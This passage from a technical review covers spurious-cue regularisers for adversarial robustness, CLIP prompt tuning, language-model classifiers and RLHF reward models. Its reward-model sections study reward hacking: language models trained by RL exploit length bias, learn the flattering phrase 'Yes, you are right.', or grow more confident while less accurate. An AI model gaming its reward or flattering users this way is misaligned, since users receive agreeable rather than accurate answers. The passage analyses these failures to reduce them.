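The tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-18. "Attacked" means accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks. TRADES and adversarial logit pairing are variants of adversarial training that also train the model to give similar outputs for clean and attacked copies of an image.

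| Dataset | Base method | Attacked, base | Attacked, with LFRC | Clean, base | Clean, with LFRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 46.8 | 47.6 | 83.3 | 82.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 48.3 | 49.4 | 81.9 | 82.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial logit pairing | 47.4 | 48.2 | 84.0 | 83.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 22.4 | 23.7 | 57.1 | 55.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 23.1 | 24.6 | 54.0 | 55.9 |
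| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial logit pairing | 21.1 | 22.8 | 58.6 | 59.2 |

LFRC raises accuracy under attack by 1.2 points on average and leaves clean accuracy about the same. It also helps against weaker attacks and against attacks made without access to the model's internals. The gains are consistent but small, and the tables don't show variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, a larger network gained 0.6 points or less. The form of the penalty also matters, since accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.6% with the plain absolute difference in place of the exponential, no better than with adversarial training alone.

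In another test, adding LFRC to ordinary training gave 50.1% accuracy under PGD, about the same as adversarial training. The method still needs attacked images, so this result does not show that a relational term alone can replace adversarial training. The published results for this version also do not include AutoAttack.

LFRC does nothing to discourage reliance on a spurious cue. Its penalty uses the similarities among clean samples as the target, so if a network represents birds by their backgrounds, the penalty encourages it to keep doing so under attack. Tests on CIFAR can't reveal this because the dataset has no labelled spurious cue.

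### Later work on representations under attack

Several later methods also constrain representations under attack, mostly in models that link images and text. *AGFT* (2026) describes how to fine-tune CLIP on attacked images while preserving the original model's pattern of similarities between images and text descriptions. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines a text-guided method with FARE, which pulls the representation of each attacked image towards that of its clean version. FARE therefore does not use relations between different samples. Adversarial training has also used contrastive losses, as in *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (2025).

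Stable representations do not guarantee correct predictions. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that, in small networks trained on handwritten digits, ranking defences by accuracy under attack can give the opposite order to ranking them by how stable their representations are. Attackers can also target the similarities between samples. *Beyond Decision Boundaries* (2026) describes attacks that push matching pairs apart and non-matching pairs together.

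### How adversarial training can strengthen a cue

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi found that adversarial training often increases a model's reliance on spurious cues. It should reduce that reliance if spurious cues and adversarial examples exploited the same weakness. The result depends on the *norm* used to limit the attacker's changes to the input. An ℓ1 limit applies to the sum of the sizes of all the changes, an ℓ2 limit to the square root of the sum of their squares, and an ℓ∞ limit to the largest single change.

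The two-coordinate example shows why the norm matters. A waterbird on water is (1, 1), and a linear model classifies it as a waterbird if its output is positive. The table gives the smallest change that brings the output to zero.

| Attack limit | Model uses only the bird | Model uses bird and background equally |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 2 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ∞, background coordinate 3 instead of 1 | 1 | 2 |
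| ℓ∞, background coordinate 0.5 instead of 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

If the model uses the background, an attacker limited in ℓ1 or ℓ2 must overcome two features with one budget. Under ℓ∞, the attacker can change each feature by the full budget, so the background helps only if it is larger in scale than the bird. But for a waterbird on land, (1, −1), the model with equal weights outputs zero before any attack.

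Moayeri and colleagues analyse linear regression with normally distributed features, where the label depends only on the core features plus noise. They prove that for weights θ and an attack budget ε in the norm ℓp, the expected squared error under the worst attack is

$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta)=c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\sigma_\theta+\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2$$

Here $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the mean squared error without an attack, $c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$ and $c_2=1-c_1^2\approx 0.36$. The proof shows that the worst attack adds $\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ to the absolute error of every sample, then averages the squared result over normally distributed errors. The weight norm $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ is the largest absolute weight for an ℓ1 attack, the square root of the sum of squared weights for ℓ2 and the sum of absolute weights for ℓ∞. Adversarial training under ℓ2 therefore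 resembles a ridge penalty, which also moves weight onto a correlated cue.

To find when reliance on the cue rises, the researchers numerically minimised the theorem's formula for the loss, using two core and three spurious features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2, a larger attack budget increased the spurious features' share of the squared weights. Under ℓ∞, the share rose only when they scaled up the spurious features. When they weakened the correlations, a model that used all the features lost more accuracy than one restricted to the core features.

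The scale condition for ℓ∞ does not hold for every dataset. For ℓ∞, the formula penalises the sum of absolute weights, as the L1 penalty does, so it can favour a shortcut that summarises several causes, even if the shortcut is no larger in scale than the core features. The analysis also assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate inputs, which is more realistic for a background than for an object's colour.

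### Tests on trained networks

Moayeri and colleagues then tested twenty networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The networks were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s, half trained against ℓ2 attacks and half against ℓ∞ attacks, with five budgets for each type of attack. The table compares them with ordinarily trained networks.

| Dataset | Measure | ℓ2 networks | ℓ∞ networks |
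|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | Accuracy lost when backgrounds come from random classes instead of the object's class | Larger loss in 9 of 10 | Larger loss in 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Gap in accuracy between usual and unusual backgrounds | Larger gap in 10 of 10 | Larger gap in 6 of 10 |
| RIVAL10 | Harm from noise on the object, relative to noise on the background | Lower | Lower |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | The same, for core and other regions | Lower | Not consistently lower |

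The last two measures fall when a network depends less on the object. The ℓ2 results are all in the same direction. For ℓ∞, the counts of five and six networks out of ten are about what chance would produce. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that backgrounds are a smaller-scale cue in Salient ImageNet-1M, which has 1,000 classes, than in RIVAL10, which has ten.

Adversarially trained networks are also less accurate in general. The ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ2 budget scores 56.1% on clean ImageNet images, against 75.8% for the ordinary one, and weaker features could widen the Waterbirds gap even if the network relied no more on backgrounds. Two results make weaker features less likely to be the whole explanation. On ImageNet-9, that network lost 18.9% of its accuracy when backgrounds were randomized, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary one. Across the twenty networks, accuracy on noisy or blurred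 images fell roughly in proportion to ImageNet accuracy, while accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual settings and positions, fell further.

### A cue can make a model harder to attack

A spurious cue can even improve adversarial robustness. In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images, usually red for five classes and green for the other five, and trained networks in the ordinary way. The test images kept the same link between tint and class. The networks did better under attack when this link was stronger, and the benefit was up to four times as large as the benefit on clean images.

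The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, about eight times the common attack budget of 8/255. An attacker with that budget could not remove it, so a relational regulariser that stopped a model from relying on such a cue could lower accuracy under attack wherever the cue still predicts the label.

Adversarial training can also make a model more robust to spurious cues. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, trained a linear classifier, used it to attack the training samples, and trained a second classifier on the result. They tested both on balanced data, where the cue was uninformative. With ℓ∞ attacks, the second classifier did better than the first over a wide range of settings when the cue was only moderately linked to the label. When the link was strong, the attacks helped if the core feature separated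 the classes better than the cue did, but could do harm if the cue separated them better.

This fits the scale argument, because an ℓ∞ attack reduces every feature by the same amount and so weakens the smaller ones most. Adversarial training with new attacks at each step gave similar patterns. All the data were synthetic and had two features. The attack budget in the main analysis was only 0.01, while the features were centred between 0.5 and 3 away from zero.

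### Robustness that fails on new classes

In *Learning What Not to Learn*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) study a related failure in CLIP. Prompt tuning leaves CLIP's networks unchanged and replaces a phrase such as "a photo of a" with a few learned vectors in front of the class name. Adversarial prompt tuning trains those vectors on attacked images. As training continued on one dataset, the loss under attack stayed stable for the classes seen in training but rose for new ones.

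They attribute this to shortcuts and illustrate it with a core feature and a shortcut feature. The two classes are centred at ±1.5 on the core feature and ±3 on the shortcut. An ℓ∞ attacker must therefore move a typical sample by 3 to fool a model that uses only the shortcut, but by only 1.5 if the model uses only the core feature. As expected, adversarial prompt tuning favoured the shortcut. When the new classes reversed the shortcut, accuracy under attack was zero.

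The proposed remedy, ADAPT, trains extra "decoy" prompts alongside the real one. Each decoy must classify attacked images correctly while staying unlike an ordinary hand-written prompt, a constraint meant to steer the decoy towards shortcuts. The real prompt must also classify attacked images correctly, but while staying close to the hand-written prompt and at right angles to the decoys. Like relational regularisers, ADAPT aims to remove a shortcut, but it is not one of them because it compares prompts with one another, not training samples.

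The table shows average accuracy in per cent on 11 datasets, with PGD attacks of up to 4/255. TeCoA is a version of CLIP adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet, one of the 11 datasets, but not on the other ten.

| Method | Seen classes, clean | Seen classes, attacked | New classes, clean | New classes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 44.5 | 14.6 | 42.2 | 16.1 |
| Adversarial prompt tuning | 58.6 | 27.4 | 30.1 | 11.0 |
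| ADAPT | 60.0 | 27.5 | 39.0 | 15.7 |
| ADAPT with image prompts too | 56.8 | 28.5 | 41.4 | 17.8 |

Adversarial prompt tuning nearly doubles accuracy under attack on seen classes but reduces it by about a third on new classes. ADAPT recovers most of that loss, and the version with image prompts slightly outperforms TeCoA. The ranking on new classes was the same under AutoAttack on ten of the datasets.

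It is less certain that shortcuts caused the failure on real images. Clean accuracy on new classes fell by 29% relative to TeCoA, almost as much as the 32% fall under attack, so much of the problem may be ordinary overfitting to the seen classes. Removing the term that keeps the real prompt close to the hand-written one did the most damage, which also suggests overfitting. Accuracy under attack on new classes dropped to 12.5% without that term, compared with 13.2% without the right-angle term, which targets shortcuts.

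### The missing test

No published work appears to have tested a relational regulariser aimed at spurious cues against a strong *adaptive* attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. The nearest case is *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* (2024), which adds a term against spurious correlations to adversarial training and tests it under AutoAttack. But it measures spurious correlation by the gap in accuracy under attack between training and test images. That gap also grows with ordinary overfitting, so it is weak evidence about any particular cue.

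Weak tests have often made defences look better than they are. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 published defences and almost always found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. Under the checklist summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), an evaluation should use varied attacks, check that they have converged, and include adaptive attacks. AutoAttack covers the first two. It includes two versions of PGD, a search for the smallest change that fools the model, and an attack that uses only the model's outputs.

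Running AutoAttack on these methods should be easy, because most relational regularisers act only during training and the trained model is an ordinary network. An adaptive attack could also push a waterbird's representation towards those of landbirds. The methods would probably do poorly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduces nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, and the ordinary networks tested by Mouton and colleagues fell almost to zero. Until someone shows otherwise, users should assume that a network trained with Correct-N-Contrast or SpurCon is just as easy to fool.

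A more useful experiment would add a relational regulariser to adversarial training on a dataset with a known spurious cue, and report accuracy under attack for each group. Overall accuracy could be misleading, as the tinted images show, because a network can become more accurate under attack on images of ducks on lakes by relying more on the lake.

Methods that infer minority examples from a first model's mistakes may help an attacker who can tamper with the training data. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) reports that Just Train Twice amplifies poisoned samples, presumably because the first model misclassifies them, as it does real minority examples. In one test on CelebA, the attack succeeded much more often with Just Train Twice than with ordinary training, even though worst-group accuracy improved. Correct-N-Contrast also uses a first model's mistakes to select samples, so it could have the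 same weakness.

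## Have these methods been tried on large language models and reward models?

InterpoLL improved language models of up to 3 billion parameters, but only as classifiers. There is much less evidence for models that write answers. A few studies have added relational terms to *reward models*, which score a language model's answers, and even fewer have then trained a language model on those scores.

### Measuring how far a cue and a concept overlap

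Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, a student workshop paper at the computational linguistics conference ACL, fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, as classifiers. There were three cues:

- Capitalisation: in SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, negative sentences are in capitals and positive ones in lower case.
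- Speaker prefix: positive sentences begin with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:".
- Word overlap: in MultiNLI, sentence pairs that share many words are usually entailments.

When the capitalisation cue was applied to 99% of 2,000 training sentences, Llama's accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, and Gemma's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. SST-2 sentences are already in lower case, so every unaltered test sentence carries the cue for "positive". A model that used only capitalisation would classify them all as positive and score about 50%, as Llama did. Only about ten training sentences, the negative ones left in lower case, contradicted the cue.

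Singh's measure is called correlation-dependent representational entanglement (CDRE). At regular points in training, Singh fits two linear classifiers, or *probes*, to the representations at each layer. One predicts the label and the other predicts the cue. If their weight vectors are $w_c$ and $w_s$, then

$$\mathrm{CDRE}=\frac{|w_c\cdot w_s|}{\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert w_s\rVert}$$

Suppose the label direction is (1, 0). A cue direction of (0, 1) gives a CDRE of 0. A cue direction of (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6, so changing the cue also moves a sentence towards one of the labels. A cue with a low CDRE can still be detectable, and a probe could identify the speaker prefix almost perfectly even where Singh reports a CDRE near zero.

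### Turning the measure into a penalty

The method projects the final-layer representations onto both directions and penalises the correlation between the projections, with a weight of 0.1 in the training loss. After the first 50 steps, it refits the probes every 10 steps on a balanced pool of examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent on test data where the cue does not predict the label, after training on 10,000 examples at the 99% setting.

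| Cue | Model | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | CDRE penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | Llama | 69.6 | 67.9 | 79.6 |
| Capitalisation | Gemma | 61.2 | 62.7 | 71.2 |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2 | 81.6 | 90.2 |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3 | 81.6 | 91.3 |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0 | 88.1 | 85.8 |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2 | 88.9 | 88.0 |

Just Train Twice had little to work with on capitalisation, since Llama's first model misclassified only 7 of the 10,000 training sentences.

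Singh explains the speaker-prefix result by saying there was no overlap to remove. After ordinary training, CDRE for capitalisation was 0.28 on Llama and 0.23 on Gemma, but for the prefix it was below 0.01 on both. The paper's plots weaken this explanation, because in the smaller training runs CDRE for the prefix was roughly 0.08 to 0.15, close to the values for word overlap, where the penalty appeared to help. Relying on the prefix also hurt Llama in those runs. It was 30 points less accurate without the prefix than with it, twice the gap for word overlap. A simpler explanation is that models given ordinary training on 10,000 examples already scored 86% to 88%, which left less room for improvement.

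The successful results also need replication. All four gains are exactly 10.0 points, which would be an unlikely coincidence across two models and two tasks. The penalty results come from a single random seed. Other seeds are plotted only for training without the penalty, and their curves are labeled "illustrative".

CDRE regularisation is loosely relational. A correlation takes several samples to compute, and each probe direction comes from a contrast between samples, much as SCER estimates its directions from group means. But the method never pairs samples of one class that differ in the cue. Like the unweighted MMD penalty, it may also discourage use of the core feature, because it seems to calculate the correlation on ordinary training batches. If a cue matches the label 99% of the time in those batches, a perfect sentiment score and a perfect capitalisation score have a correlation of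 0.98, even when their directions are at right angles.

### How reward models pick up cues

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. For a prompt x, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the usual loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). This loss already compares two samples, but it does nothing to discourage a cue. If people's preferred answers tend to be longer, giving points for length lowers the loss. Reinforcement learning then trains a language model to write high-scoring answers, so the language model learns to exploit whatever the reward model wrongly rewards.

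Tests of reward models also contain spurious cues. In the maths part of RewardBench, a standard test, every correct solution puts its answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under a heading. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the two formats and found that accuracy could drop from over 95% to 73%.

### MMD penalties on scores

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort answers into bins by the value of the cue, such as length, and penalise the MMD between the scores in every two bins:

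$$L_{\text{preference}}+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}\big(r\text{ in bin }m,\;r\text{ in bin }m'\big)$$

The unconditional version uses all answers together, while the conditional version compares preferred answers only with preferred ones and rejected answers only with rejected ones. This corresponds to comparing groups within a class. Wang and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B against each reward model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, so their results are for the trained language model.

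To test flattery, they put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and of the rejected answer in the rest. They then sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty, and 19.8% with the conditional penalty. The conditional penalty did better, as expected from the earlier argument for comparing within classes.

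The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because a single answer without the phrase removes a prompt from the count. If the phrase were equally likely for every prompt, its frequency would have fallen only from 99.8% to 96.8% of answers. The user's suggested answer was also correct in every prompt, so the test measures whether a model drops a stock phrase, not whether it stops endorsing false claims.

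In another experiment, every positive review in the training data mentioned one concept, such as food. The table shows averages over three concepts per dataset. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept. Bias is how far the concept's presence shifts predictions towards one label, with zero meaning no shift.

| Reviews | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, unconditional | Accuracy, conditional | Bias, ordinary | Bias, unconditional | Bias, conditional |
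|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1 | 97.7 | 98.6 | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9 | 88.0 | 57.6 | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0 | 65.3 | 82.4 | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Bias falls in every case, but on IMDB the conditional penalty also lowers accuracy to near chance, and a model that guesses at random has little bias. The gain on Yelp is over a weak baseline. BERT, a far smaller model, scored 85% on Yelp in Kaushik and colleagues' work after training only on film reviews.

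To study length bias, Wang and colleagues compared 60 language models trained with the penalty against 56 trained with an ordinary reward model, most of the latter with an explicit deduction for length. The models trained with the penalty generally won more often against the starting model. However, with 30 length bins, a batch of 256 answers has only about nine per bin, so the MMD estimates are noisy. In a test on decisions about people, the unconditional penalty reduced a discrimination score from 0.121 to 0.058, with little effect on the general quality of answers.

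Other researchers have tested the penalty only on reward models. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. When they targeted length in maths solutions, the penalty raised accuracy in choosing the better answer from 67.9% to 69.3% on familiar data and from 83.0% to 83.6% on other datasets. When they targeted a stock phrase added mostly to preferred answers, accuracy on familiar data rose more, from 59.2% to 67.1%. This recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy the ordinary reward model had lost because of the phrase.

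### Pairs of answers

Paired data can remove a cue without a distance between groups. Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer. Labelling them a tie gives the loss

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where Δ is the difference between their scores. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2, so training reduces the points given for length.

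Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combine ties with edited answers in a method called Crome, which does not require anyone to name the cue:

1. A language model lists qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of those qualities better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
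3. The method attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them ties. An accurate explanation of rainbows and a shorter, inaccurate one are equally useless to someone asking how to bake bread, but they still differ in length.

The printed formula for the total loss has the wrong sign on the tie term, though the text makes the intention clear. A reward model could satisfy these ties by giving every off-topic answer the same low score, while still rewarding length in relevant answers. The experiments suggest the ties have a further effect, because every type of tie tested gave better results than edited answers alone.

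Crome raised the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B from 81.2% to 87.8%, compared with 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds training pairs. Srivastava and colleagues also sampled 32 answers per prompt and used each reward model to select one, but they did not train a language model on the scores. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the answer selected with Crome in 45% of cases and the one selected with the ordinary reward model in 22%.

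Wu and colleagues isolate the benefit of comparison more clearly. They pair each answer y with a paraphrase ỹ and add a penalty to the loss for predicting a human rating s:

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+10\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

The control adds the same paraphrases as extra training samples but does not compare them with the originals. The table shows average percentage accuracy across the four parts of RewardBench, before and after changes such as typos, paraphrases and irrelevant additions.

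| Training | Original inputs | Altered inputs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.9 | 68.4 | 15.5 |
| Paraphrases as extra samples | 81.4 | 68.8 | 12.6 |
| Paraphrase penalty | 80.2 | 70.6 | 9.6 |

The comparison raises the score on altered inputs by 1.9 points and lowers it on the original ones by 1.2. The score drops less between original and altered inputs than it does with ordinary training, but more than half of that difference comes from a lower score on the original inputs. The language model still improved. Wu and colleagues used each reward model to select the best of 64 sampled answers, then tested those answers directly and also fine-tuned a language model on them. Across these tests, a judge model consistently rated the answers obtained with the penalised reward model above those obtained with the ordinary one, with a win rate of up to 59%.

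Ties can also be used without a reward model, in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model directly on preference pairs. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) credits Moya and colleagues with showing that ties reduce reliance on spurious features in this setting, and develops a way to choose the most useful ties when the training budget is limited.

### Does a better reward model produce a better language model?

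A reward model's accuracy poorly predicts how well the language model trained with it will perform. Yang and colleagues also tested GoalRM, which adds a contrastive term to help separate preferred from rejected answers, and InfoRM, which limits how much information the representation can hold. The table gives percentage accuracy on unfamiliar maths datasets. Before reinforcement learning, the language model scored 80.0%.

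| Reward model | Its accuracy in choosing answers | Accuracy of the trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0 | 83.1 |
| GoalRM | 82.2 | 88.5 |
| InfoRM | 82.5 | 49.9 |

The reward models differ by less than a point, while the language models differ by 39.

Removing one cue can also shift a model's reliance to another, as in the earlier example with two cues. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with a reward that subtracts points for every token (a word or part of one). Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, and the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. The likely reason is that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to favour confident answers. This penalty is not relational, but a relational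 penalty on length could have the same side effect.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can always show whether a cue has been removed or replaced by another. The same reward model can have either effect, depending on the language model it trains. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out replacement. They advise testing each reward model with at least two language models and tracking length, confidence and flattery together.

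They also retested a published length correction on five reward models. When answers to all prompts were pooled, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length preference than before. The MMD penalty used by Wang and colleagues also pools answers across prompts, so it could miss the same problem.
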